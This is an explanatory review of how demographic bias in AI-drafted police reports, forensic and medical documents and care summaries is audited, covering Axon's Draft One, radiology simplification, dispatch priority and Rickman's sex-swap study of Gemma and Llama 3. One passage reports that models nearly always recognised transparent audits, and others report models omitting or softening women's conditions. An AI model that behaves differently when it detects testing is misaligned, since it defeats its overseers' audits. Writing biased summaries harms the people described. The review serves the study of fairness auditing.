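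The AI-assisted narratives also scored lower for "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" (0.76 against 1.9). This may better protect the presumption of innocence, as Axon suggests, but "ran" is the accurate word if the suspect ran. The officers' figure covers 66 narratives, although the experts rated only 59, and Axon doesn't explain the difference.

None of these ratings compare suspects of different races, so they are evidence about the reports' general tone, not about demographic bias. The same is true of a later independent study, described by the ACLU, in which 92 senior officers reviewed 80 reports for quality.

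Axon ran all of these tests on its own product. Journals may prefer studies that find bias, but a company has little reason to publish a test that its product failed. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because Axon has not made its prompt public. Its web page gives no error rates for the two race tests and no explanation of how Axon scored completeness or consistency, though the company promised more detailed reports.

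### Radiology reports for different readers

In the clearest counterexample, *Even with ChatGPT, race matters*, Amin, Forman and Davis (2024) also kept the source text fixed. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to simplify 750 radiology reports, which can contain terms such as "Kerley B lines" (extra fluid in the lungs; Connecticut Public, 2024). Each request began with the reader's race, using the five main categories of the US census.

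GPT-3.5 wrote at a significantly higher reading level for White and Asian readers than for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native readers. GPT-4 wrote at a higher level for Asian readers than for American Indian or Alaska Native readers and Pacific Islanders. These differences appeared even though the findings in each report were the same for every reader.

Hanna and colleagues also measured reading level, in models from the same two families, and found no difference. The prompts may explain this, because "I am a Black patient" in the radiology study identifies the person asking, while race in the HIV study was one field among several in a table of hospital data. Sample size may also matter. The radiology study had 750 texts per group and the HIV study had 100. If the texts vary equally, random error is about 2.7 times smaller in the radiology study, so it could detect gaps that the HIV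 study would miss.

Simpler text isn't always worse, and many patients would welcome it. But race is a poor guide to which patients would, and a doctor who chose the reading level by race would have trouble defending the choice.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) found that when models wrote or summarized radiology reports, their texts overlapped more with the human reference versions for Black, female and younger patients than for White, male and older ones, which is the less expected direction. The patients had different scans and reports, so this was not a counterfactual audit, and some groups' reports may have been easier to summarize.

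### Finding no difference and showing equality

A significance test assumes that the groups are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it. The test can fail to reject the assumption because the groups are equal, but also because there are too few documents or the measure is crude.

Suppose that none of Axon's 382 drafts about Black suspects had contained an error. (Axon did not report this.) The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 382 clean drafts in a row is (1 − p)³⁸², and the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

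(1 − p)³⁸² = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 382 ≈ 0.8%.

A police force that produced 50,000 such drafts a year could then have nearly 400 with errors. If the checked drafts about White suspects also had no errors, the true error rate might still be zero for White suspects and 0.8% for Black suspects. That gap would be slightly larger than the 0.67 percentage points that Himmelstein and colleagues found between Black and White patients in admission notes written by humans, so a perfect score on 382 reports could not rule out a bias as large as the human one.

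The uncertainty grows when the sample contains some errors. If 19 drafts in each group of 382 left out a relevant fact, both observed rates would be 5%. The true rates could still differ by about 3 percentage points in either direction, if the groups are treated as independent. Matched transcripts would narrow that range by an amount that depends on how often the same transcript leads to an omission in every version.

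An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever says the groups are equal. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then calculates the range of differences compatible with the data. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin. A small or noisy study will usually fail this test, even though an ordinary significance test on the same data would usually give a result of "no difference".

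Showing that omission rates are equivalent across groups can take a lot of data. If the omission rate is 5% in both groups and the equivalence margin is 1 percentage point, an auditor would need roughly 8,000 independent drafts per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. A company that owns the software can generate that many cheaply, but checking them for missing facts is expensive.

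Axon gives no margin for its race tests, but for its expert ratings it set one that let Draft One score up to 0.25 points lower and still count as good enough. If every rating is independent, the published ratings rule out, with 95% confidence, a shortfall in neutrality of more than about 0.21 points. Each expert rated ten narratives, so the ratings weren't quite independent, and Draft One passes only narrowly.

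Young and Matthews show how much testing for equivalence can change a conclusion. In their larger study, 17 models answered questions about 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of the researchers' own. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups stayed significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale, which is good evidence of equal treatment.

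The evidence of equal treatment was weaker for opioids. Young and Matthews' first study, which had only six cases, also found no significant difference in recommending strong opioids, but its data were compatible with gaps of 20 percentage points or more. They describe this as no detected difference, not as proof that none exists. They also had each model explain its answer in a sentence but did not analyze those sentences, so even their firmest evidence of equality concerns the models' ratings, not their prose.

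## The case that people should write forensic conclusions

A model that treated every group alike could still be the wrong author for a forensic opinion. Opposing lawyers can question whoever gives the opinion, and the court has to decide how much of it to believe. In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026), Hudon concludes that AI can help "around the report" but that a person should do the reasoning inside it.

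### Opinions that someone has to defend

Suppose a man charged with assault says he was hearing voices at the time. The court asks a psychiatrist whether the man was responsible for his actions, and the case file is 900 pages long. According to Hudon, a model may index the file, put the events in order, transcribe the interview and summarize the records, because someone can check that work against the documents. The psychiatrist has to decide whether the man is faking, which witnesses to believe and whether his illness meets the legal test.

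Professional guidance asks forensic psychiatrists to separate verified facts from unverified ones, disclose the limits of their assessment and show how the facts lead to the opinion. In court, the psychiatrist can explain why she trusted a nurse's notes over a brother's account, and she can change her mind if a lawyer produces a new record. A model can also write an explanation, but Hudon points out that nobody can directly inspect how it reached its answer, so the explanation may not describe the real process. Professional bodies also can't discipline a model.

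Hudon accepts that human experts can be biased, citing a review of 24 studies that identified ten kinds of cognitive bias in forensic psychiatry, with gender bias among the most discussed. An audit showing that a model was less biased than psychiatrists would therefore answer only part of the argument. Hudon concedes that little research has directly examined models writing forensic psychiatric reports, a gap that better studies could fill.

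One objection is that an expert who signs a report is responsible for it, whoever drafted it, and could honestly adopt a model's draft after testing it against the file. Hudon worries that a fluent draft could shape the expert's opinion and hide missing evidence. The Academy of Experts, whose guidance Hudon cites, classes AI-generated opinion as an extreme risk and says that using AI to write the whole report clearly violates an expert's duties. This guidance is a professional judgment, though, and doesn't measure how much drafts influence the experts who read them.

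Summaries are the weak point in Hudon's division of labor. In one study Hudon cites, GPT-4 Turbo's discharge narratives contained fewer invented statements than physicians' did (0.23 against 0.31 per narrative) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 against 0.86). In a test of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 of 100 summaries contained inventions and 25 contained omissions. Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous error in forensic work, since one missing sentence about a contradictory witness can change the meaning of a report. But the only sure way to catch an omission is to read the file, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. If a model left out different facts for men and women, the psychiatrist would be reasoning from an already biased summary.

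Hudon also lets a model polish the language once the expert has formed an opinion, but warns that even harmless-looking help with wording can change how certainty, credibility or blame comes across. Changing "he may have understood" to "he understood", for example, could decide a case. Polishing seems safe only if the expert compares the new text with the old line by line. Hudon also recommends that experts record the tool, its version, the prompt, the source documents, and what the reviewer accepted or rejected.

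### Police reports as an officer's own account

A police report contains a witness's account and, often, the legal justification for a stop, search or arrest. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) contrasts two views of a report's purpose. The narrow view is that a report records an incident, so it doesn't matter who writes it as long as it is accurate. On the broader view, the report is also a way to hold officers accountable, so it matters who writes it.

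Stanley, making the ACLU's case against AI-drafted reports, argues that having to write down why she searched someone reminds an officer of the limits on her power and lets her supervisor see whether she understood them. If software drafts her reasons first, some of that discipline may disappear. Ferguson raises a similar concern with the phrase "generative suspicion." Courts have traditionally judged whether an officer had reasonable suspicion or probable cause from facts that the officer set down. A model that fills factual or legal gaps in the officer's account could change what courts are judging.

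Stanley argues that an officer's memory and a body-camera recording are separate evidence, and each can expose errors in the other. If the officer first reads a draft based on the recording, her memory can change, and the court is left with the recording and a summary of it. The recording might also include a remark about drugs that the officer never heard, and a report that mentioned it could make an unlawful search look justified. Even if the draft were accurate and free of demographic bias, the defendant would have lost a fair chance to challenge the search.

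Supporters of regulated use start with its benefits. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 524* (2025), notes that proponents expect to save time, although Stanley cites a randomized trial in one police department that found no saving. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system in England and Wales, identifies 15 police tasks that language models could perform, along with 17 risks. A detail that a model adds to a witness statement may make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. It may also ruin a sound case if the defense discovers it and the witness then looks unreliable.

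Calder and colleagues expect that good practice could reduce many of these risks. That is plausible, but listing risks doesn't show how much any safeguard reduces them. Safeguards also help only if agencies leave them on. Axon's Draft One excludes felonies and arrests by default, but Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that most agencies already using the tool used it for all incidents.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused for now to accept narratives written with AI, but they hope the tools will become reliable enough. Stanley suggests a compromise: the officer dictates her own account, software transcribes and tidies it, and the department keeps the recording. This looks better than drafting from body-camera audio, because the officer still has to remember the incident and give her own reasons. The transcript would still need to be checked for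 speech recognition errors, which may be more common for some officers than others.

### Irrelevant facts and expert judgment

Contextual bias occurs when information that shouldn't affect an expert's judgment changes it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of handwriting experts who hear that a suspect has confessed. They become more likely to conclude that the suspect wrote the signature from the crime scene, although the confession may be false and has no bearing on the handwriting. This can happen without the experts intending or noticing it.

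Removing all context isn't a solution. A pathologist can often establish the cause of death, such as a gunshot wound, from the body, but the manner of death (natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined) may depend on where the gun lay or what witnesses saw. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes such information as often necessary but also a possible source of bias.

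The best-known evidence that race can be part of the problem comes from a two-part American study of forensic pathologists' decisions. The first part examined every death certificate Nevada issued over ten years for children under six. Pathologists were more likely to rule a death a homicide rather than an accident if the child was Black than if the child was White. The certificates alone can't show that the rulings were wrong, because the true share of homicides may have differed between the groups.

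The second part was an experiment that tested whether irrelevant non-medical information changed 133 forensic pathologists' rulings on the manner of death. According to *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records*, the rulings depended on information such as the child's race and who had been taking care of the child. Because the caregiver varied as well as race, the experiment is better evidence that context sways pathologists than of how much race alone does. A detective might reasonably want to know who was with the child, but that knowledge is a problem when it changes what a medical expert appears to have found in the body.

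Bias can affect what experts observe as well as what they conclude. *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment* describes two consultants who worked from the same clinical interview, one of whom reported no relevant symptoms while the other reported paranoid and bizarre delusions. This is a problem for Hudon's proposal, because a psychiatrist who writes the whole conclusion may still take the observations from a model's summary.

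### What a model would learn from past rulings

Training a model on biased rulings can reward it for reproducing the bias. Suppose that, among cases with identical medical findings, pathologists had ruled homicide for 55% of Black children and 45% of White children, and accident for the rest. With equal numbers in each group, a model that ignored race could match at most 50% of the rulings. A model that always answered "homicide" for Black children and "accident" for White children would match 55%. It would be more accurate by the usual measure, but it would widen the racial gap in homicide rulings from 10 percentage points to 100.

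The gap could also shrink. If the rates were 30% and 20%, a model that always gave the most common ruling would answer "accident" every time, and the difference in rulings would vanish. The prose might still differ, for instance if the model mentioned abuse more often in reports about Black children. So the direction of the bias in the records isn't enough to predict how biased the model will be. The mismatch between ClinicalBERT's associations and those in the hospital notes it was trained on also suggests this.

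The race recorded on a death certificate can be wrong. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compared US certificates with a later survey of next of kin. Certificates were more likely to classify homicide victims as Black and people who died of liver disease as Native American. A model trained on these certificates could learn an exaggerated link between race and homicide even if every ruling on the manner of death were correct.

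Deleting the race field might not help much, since a model could infer race from other details. The file would also still contain information about the caregiver. Separating medical findings from context would address more of the problem, though someone would still have to decide which context the pathologist needs.

### Tests on deaths and injuries

Researchers testing models on forensic cases have mostly asked whether the models agree with experts. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 118 real cases from a Chinese government library. They removed the experts' analyses and conclusions, translated the files into English, and asked GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to write a short coroner's report on each case. Two senior pathologists scored the reports from 1 to 5 against the original expert opinions.

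DeepSeek-R1 reasoned significantly better than GPT-4o and Gemini, but the four models' conclusions did not differ significantly in accuracy. All four made factual errors. Gemini, for example, described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow as hot-water scalds, which the tissue examination had ruled out. Fu and colleagues list factual errors in 27 of GPT-4o's reports and give the rate as 31.9%, but 27 of 118 cases is 22.9%. A rate of 31.9% would fit about 85 cases.

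They compared results for deaths from disease, injury and a combination of the two, but not by sex, age or ethnicity. A demographic comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because causes of death differed between the groups. The models' answers were scored against past expert opinions, so an answer that reflected a bias the models shared with the experts would have counted as correct.

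FEAT (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system for analyzing causes of death, came closer to a demographic check. It uses several model-based programs. One divides a case into tasks, others analyze evidence such as the autopsy and toxicology results, and another looks for gaps and contradictions. The system then retrieves similar past analyses by experts and drafts a long report. A small model trained on 6,739 expert analyses and their conclusions uses that report to write the conclusion.

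Four senior pathologists compared FEAT's reports with the original expert reports on 125 cases, without knowing which was which. Among other things, they judged which report showed more potential bias related to gender, race, age or other factors. Risk scores for demographic bias and potential harm were 0.3% higher for FEAT's unaided reports than for the experts' reports. If all four pathologists judged all 125 cases, the difference is one or two judgments in 500, too small to mean much. FEAT reports revised with help from doctoral students scored better than both.

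However, nobody changed the dead person's identity, so this was not a counterfactual audit. Shen and colleagues say that the retrieved analyses contain no evidence from the past cases and serve only as examples of style. That should keep facts from one case out of another, but stylistic bias could still pass from old reports to new ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that imbalances in past cases could bias the system, and they call for continuous monitoring.

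*Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT in writing autopsy clinicopathological correlations* (Turner, 2023) is a one-page article on a narrower task, writing the part of an autopsy report that connects the findings in the body with the person's illness. Its title refers to performance rather than differences between groups, and the models of 2023 are long out of date.

A Turkish study of injury reports gave ChatGPT-4 a national guideline and 20 examples, then tested it on 100 archived cases and 266 new ones. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the study, ChatGPT-4 classified 93.4% of bone fractures correctly, while human assistants classified all of them correctly. The summary gives results by type of injury but not by race, sex or age.

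A model could also rewrite an autopsy report in plain language for the family. There seems to be no published test of whether such summaries differ by the race, sex or age of the dead person or the family. An obvious check would be whether the reading level varies with the reader's race, as it did when ChatGPT simplified radiology reports.

### A test of police dispatch decisions

The closest controlled test in policing examined models' decisions rather than documents they wrote. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* and asked for a one-word priority level. The five levels ranged from no police response to an immediate specialized response. In the race tests, one version of each call described the suspect as a Black man, and the other gave no race.

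In English, when a caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, describing him as Black raised the average urgency by 0.12 levels, equivalent to moving about one call in nine up a level. When a caller had just been followed home, the same description lowered urgency by 0.22 levels, or about one call in five. It had no significant overall effect on calls about a stolen bicycle, a street fight or a stabbing. Guey and colleagues note that the followed-home result conflicts with the simple account that models exaggerate the threat from Black suspects. They suggest that safety training may have dampened models' reactions to explicit racial descriptions.

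The study compared a Black suspect with one of unstated race, so it doesn't show whether the models would treat Black and White suspects differently. The significance tests may also make differences look more certain than they are. Each model answered every version 30 times at a temperature of zero, with only ten different pairs of opening and closing phrases, so many of the answers were nearly repeats.

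A broader pattern across race, gender and religious appearance is more convincing. Demographic details changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels in either direction in the six scenarios with violence in progress, and by 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous scenarios. If the same is true of forensic reports, testing models only on obvious causes of death would miss most of the bias.

### An audit of death documents

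Researchers appear not to have published any demographic audit of model-written autopsy reports, death certificates or death investigation narratives, though they have often audited models on clinical tasks. The studies that Young and Matthews review include audits of emergency triage, psychiatric diagnosis and medical exam questions.

An audit of death documents could begin with 60 realistic files on young children whose manner of death is unclear. Four versions of each file would combine two races with two caregivers, such as a grandmother and the mother's partner. This would separate the effects of race and caregiver, which varied together in the experiment with pathologists. A fifth version would change only a trivial detail, such as the grandmother's hobby, to control for models' sensitivity to wording. With ten drafts of each version, the audit would produce 3,000 reports.

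Race would appear among the other details, as it does in a real file. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) explain why the setup matters in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and found that the models nearly always recognized a transparent audit. When the models compared candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate as much as any measured demographic difference, so an auditor should submit one file at a time.

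The auditor would record the manner of death, then check each report against a list of the facts in the file to detect inclusion bias. To detect linguistic bias, pathologists who can't see the race or caregiver could compare how the reports word the same fact. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size to confirm that their test could detect them. The auditor could similarly change "reported" to "claimed" in a few reports about one group and check whether the measures detect the change.

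Ten drafts from one file are not ten independent cases. If the racial gap in homicide rulings varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a test on 60 files could estimate the average gap to within about 5 points. Getting within 2 points would take about 380 files.

Swapping sex or age would be harder, because organs and bones reveal both. Those swaps would work better in accounts of the scene or summaries for families, when the trait has no medical relevance. Some racial swaps would also need care, since bruises can be harder to see on darker skin. For a system like FEAT, the auditor should save the past analyses retrieved for each version, because a change of race might lead the system to imitate different reports.

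### Why the first draft matters

An audit in a laboratory can generate new drafts, but auditing reports already in use requires the drafts that officers actually received. Suppose that a department's final reports use "fled" in 8% of cases with Black suspects and 5% of comparable cases with White suspects. The model may have produced the whole 3-point gap, or the officers may have added it. Write the gap in the final reports as

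final gap = gap in the drafts + change made by editing.

Without the drafts, an auditor knows only the final gap. A final gap of zero could mean that the model introduced a bias and officers removed it. Axon could test Draft One's drafts for racial differences because it had them, but a department that holds only final reports can't repeat that test on its own cases.

Running the software again doesn't recover the lost draft, because a model may write something different each time and the company may have changed the model or its instructions. Small differences can matter a great deal, as in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. If the report treats this as a confession, the draft would show whether the software or the officer made the mistake.

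An Axon product manager said the company chose not to store drafts because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Another Axon representative compared the tool to a word processor, noting that officers don't have to save every version of a report they type. EFF replies that a typed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text passes from a company's software to an officer. This distinction seems right, and it also matters for defendants' rights, because the Supreme Court's decision in Brady v. Maryland (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favors the defense. Stanley asks whether this could include an AI draft that differs from the signed report.

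California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-written report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must name the AI program, include a prominent statement that AI wrote it fully or in part, and carry the signature of an officer who has verified the facts. The agency must also record who used the program and which video or audio it used. Draft One, as EFF described it in July 2025, could not have met these requirements. The law also covers software that uses AI to enhance an officer's dictated account, so it could apply to Stanley's compromise.

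Utah requires less. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies must have a policy on generative AI, and any report written partly or wholly with generative AI must carry a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have checked it for accuracy. The law doesn't require agencies to keep drafts. The Utah Legislature's proposed *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would not have required this either, but would have made agencies publish their policies, including which safeguard settings they used. The Senate passed the amendments 28 to 0, but the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) shows no passage in the House.

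A disclaimer at least helps an auditor find AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires one, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports with a keyword search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list of their reports written with Draft One. California's law would also let an auditor compare each draft with its final version, provided the agency gave access to both. But the law doesn't require agencies to save the transcript, the prompt or the model's version number, so an auditor who found a biased draft might be unable to tell which part of the software caused the bias.

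## Does the document change when only the person's identity changes?

A counterfactual audit changes only the person's stated identity, so a systematic difference between the resulting documents comes from the model. Most published audits of medical models apply this method to a decision, such as a triage level. Applying it to prose is harder because two pages can differ in many ways that don't matter.

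### What the definition requires

Rickman uses a condition called counterfactual fairness. For Mrs. Hall's care file, this means the model must be exactly as likely to produce any given account of her needs if the file calls her Mr. Hall instead, ignoring differences in titles and pronouns.

Nobody can check that for every possible page of text. In practice an auditor picks a feature f, such as the number of illnesses named, and estimates for each file

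Δ = (average f when the file says "man") − (average f when the file says "woman").

The auditor then averages Δ over all the files. An average of zero is weaker than the formal condition. A model could name as many illnesses for women as for men but describe each one more vaguely, which is a reason to measure several features. Opposite differences in individual files could also cancel out in the average.

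The swap isn't quite a true counterfactual either, because if Mrs. Hall had lived as a man, her social worker might have asked different questions and written a different file. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own audit method in *Instability Floors*, where changing a descriptor tests whether the model's output depends on that descriptor. That seems the right test for a drafting tool, since the file is all the tool receives. But the comparison will miss any bias already in the file, because both versions contain it.

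### Making two versions of one case

Rickman began with the records of 3,046 older people and took the passage in which a social worker describes the person's needs. Keeping only passages of at least 200 words left 2,030. Rickman then dropped duplicates, passages over 500 words (too long for the available computer), and passages that made no sense with the sex changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, similarly leaves out pregnancy and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. Excluding sex-specific cases makes the comparison fair, but the results then don't cover the cases in which sex matters most.

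The obvious way to change someone's sex in a text is to replace words from a list, but "her" should sometimes become "him" and sometimes "his". For race, a rule that swaps "black" and "white" must leave "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses rules of this kind and notes that they leave names unchanged and also alter words about other people, so Mrs. Hall's mother would become her father. A language model can handle such cases, but it might make other changes too.

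Rickman had a language model, Llama 3, copy each passage, correcting only spelling and punctuation, and then rewrite the copy with the other sex, so that both versions came from the model. Software compared the two versions' word counts sentence by sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman", and Rickman discarded every pair that didn't match. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age of the people described was 82.5.

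Each health and appearance term that Rickman later counted appeared equally often in the two sets of source texts. This check matters because sentence lengths could match even if "frail" had become "slim". A greater concern is that Llama 3 prepared the texts and was then one of the models tested. That shouldn't favor either sex, though passages in Llama 3's own spelling and punctuation may have been slightly easier for it than for the other models.

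Race is harder to swap than sex because a record may state it outright or only suggest it through a name. A stated label may make a model answer more cautiously, while a name may suggest class or age as well as race. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore tests sex and name separately, changing "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to a male Keisha in one swap and to a woman called Aaliyah in another. If exchanging one Black woman's name for another's changes the answer as often as changing the sex does, the model is probably reacting to names in general.

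Young and Matthews used at least two names for each group in their audit of pain ratings, and the choice of name affected the results for one small model, Gemma 3. It rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the audit would have seemed to show a slight bias against them.

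### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model's decisions vary between identical runs. They ran 16 invented cases through a clinical system ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The system's action differed in 8.7% of the pairs. Decisions about escalation to intensive care differed in 2.2%, and decisions about caution with controlled drugs, for which the system had no criteria, differed in 17.9%. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

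Even with such a baseline, the number of outputs that change after a swap is a poor measure of bias, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a model writes "noncompliant" in a share p of its drafts about Mr. Hall and a share q of its drafts about Mrs. Hall. The chance that one draft of each will differ on this point is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets adds up how often two drafts from the same version differ, for each version, and half of it is the average. Bias contributes only the last term. If p is 10% and q is 20%, the model uses a stigmatizing word twice as often for the woman. The drafts then differ in 26% of pairs, but only 1 of those 26 percentage points is due to bias. The other 25 come from variation between drafts of the same version.

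Checking which draft contains the word when only one does reveals far more. In this example, the word would appear only in Mrs. Hall's draft in 18 of 100 pairs, and only in Mr. Hall's in 8. Without bias, the two numbers would be equal on average. About 200 independent pairs would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance.

Some auditors try to remove the randomness instead. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) set its models to always choose the most likely next word. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, such settings stopped three of four locally run models from giving contradictory answers, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave them. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model. Neither remedy suits documents very well, because an auditor can't take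 a majority vote among five clinical notes, and an audit of a commercial scribe has to test the settings its customers use.

Another technique gives both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Young and Matthews found that this helped a lot with some models and not at all with others, including every seeded model that reasoned at length before answering. It would probably help even less with a full page of text, because the two drafts stop lining up after the first different word. The dependable solution is to generate many drafts of each version and compare the averages.

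### The long-term care study

Rickman had four models summarize both versions of all 617 passages. Meta and Google released two of them, Llama 3 and Gemma, in 2024. The other two, BART and T5, date from 2019 and were included for comparison. Each model summarized each version at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to no limit, for a total of 29,616 summaries. The six lengths served as repeats, though they are not quite the same as six runs under identical conditions.

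To measure inclusion bias, Rickman counted terms on four themes. These are the totals for the two newer models.

| Theme | Gemma, men | Gemma, women | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 | 13,618 | 13,696 |
| Mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 | 2,912 | 2,930 |
| Physical appearance | 2,014 | 1,832 | 1,844 | 1,854 |
| Subjective language | 22,153 | 22,143 | 14,767 | 14,958 |

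Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex and used 674 more physical health terms for men than for women, a difference of 4.7%. Men's summaries averaged 4.07 terms and women's 3.89. That is roughly one extra term in every five or six summaries, which is too small a difference to notice by comparing a few of them.

The gap is still too large for chance to be a likely explanation. If each of the 29,456 terms had been equally likely to appear in a man's or a woman's summary, the difference between the totals would typically have been about 170. This simple test ignores the tendency of terms to cluster, since a summary that mentions a fall may also mention the fracture. But clustering would have to roughly quadruple the variance before the difference stopped being significant.

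In relative terms, the gaps were wider for mental health (8%) and physical appearance (10%). Llama 3's differences were small, slightly in the opposite direction, and not significant. It also showed no significant sex difference in any individual word or in overall sentiment. Rickman discarded one sentiment measure that was itself sensitive to sex, and both remaining measures rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. A care manager who reads a positive summary may conclude that the person needs less help, so a more positive summary is not necessarily better.

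Gemma used different words for men and women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", as in "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments. In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man could not get out into the community, but that a woman with the same file was able to manage her daily activities despite her mobility and memory problems.

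In other pairs, the woman's summary left out facts that were given for the man. One man was hospitalized after a fall and treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned the fall and then "subsequent health complications". Another man had a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck. The matching summary said only that the text described the woman's current situation and healthcare needs.

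Rickman picked these pairs as illustrations. Any one of them could have come out differently on another run, so the totals are the real evidence. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes and again found that Gemma mentioned health more for men, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

The largest difference was in the word "text", which has no medical meaning. Gemma used it 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. This difference in openings may explain part of the gap in health terms, since describing the document uses up space without naming an illness, which matters when a summary is limited to 50 tokens. If so, the gap in health terms should be widest in the shortest summaries. Rickman found no significant pattern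 of that kind in sentiment, but reports the health terms only as totals over all lengths.

### Omitted or invented?

If a man's summary mentions dementia and the matching woman's summary doesn't, the model may have left it out for her or made it up for him. To check which, Rickman searched the source texts and the summaries for 54 medical terms. The four models together named a diagnosis that was missing from the source 18 times, 11 for women and seven for men, out of 1,599,264 possible cases (29,616 summaries × 54 terms).

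The denominator makes the rate of invented diagnoses look too low, because no model was likely to add most of the 54 diagnoses to a given file. One invented diagnosis per 1,645 summaries is a more useful figure, but it is still far too low to explain Gemma's results. Even if Gemma had made all seven of the inventions about men, they could not produce a gap of 674 terms, so Gemma must have been omitting women's conditions or describing them vaguely.

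The check covered only named diagnoses. It would not have detected a case where the model described a man's history as "complex" and the social worker hadn't, so some of the difference in emphasis could still come from wording that the model added for men.

With the older models, the summaries for men and women differed mostly in which facts they kept. T5 wrote "He is fine" in one summary and "She was dishevelled" in its pair. BART's summary for one woman included a sentence about her unwise decisions over her care, which the man's lacked. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single such sentence could still influence a care worker. This is a limit of the method, because an audit measures tendencies across many summaries rather than the effect of one summary on the person it describes.

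It is uncertain how far the results generalize. The source texts were short, came from one part of London and dated from 2010 to 2020. The audit changed sex but not ethnicity, although the records included both. Rickman also cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content, so the model's good result may be specific to care records.

Real care records are confidential, which makes such work hard to repeat. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) at NHS England partly address this in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*. They released invented records for 70 hospital patients, with about 20 to 50 notes each, and included a sex-swap test for discharge summaries based on Rickman's. Anyone can use these records, which are much longer than Rickman's passages. But GPT-4o wrote them, and its writing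 has patterns of its own. In early versions, for example, it gave nearly every patient a penicillin allergy. Its notes may therefore be easier for another model to summarize than those of a tired doctor.

### Clinical notes from altered conversations

An AI scribe has to pick the facts out of a conversation that may also include small talk, complaints and insults, whereas a care summary condenses text that someone has already organized. The software company Oracle audited AI-written SOAP notes in *Benchmark to Audit LLM Generated Clinical Notes for Disparities* (first version 2024). SOAP is the standard format with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan.

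Oracle's researchers took sets of 93 and 47 dialogues and added either stereotyped or hostile remarks or statements of race, age or sex. They then had three models write the notes.

These additions test different things. A hostile remark is an event in the visit that may belong in the note. If the note then describes the patient as difficult, the cause may be the remark rather than the patient's identity. Stating that a patient is Black comes closer to a counterfactual audit, but as with the police dispatch test, a comparison with White patients requires a version that states "White" in the same place.

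The number of altered notes also has to be compared with the number that would change between identical runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that stating the patient's race changed the assessment in 12 of 93 notes. If assessments varied between identical runs as often as actions did in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main test, about eight of the 93 would have changed anyway, and 12 or more would change by chance roughly one time in ten. The expected number would be two at the rate of the steadiest of their six models and 22 at the rate of the least steady. In a set of 47 dialogues, it would be one and 11, respectively.

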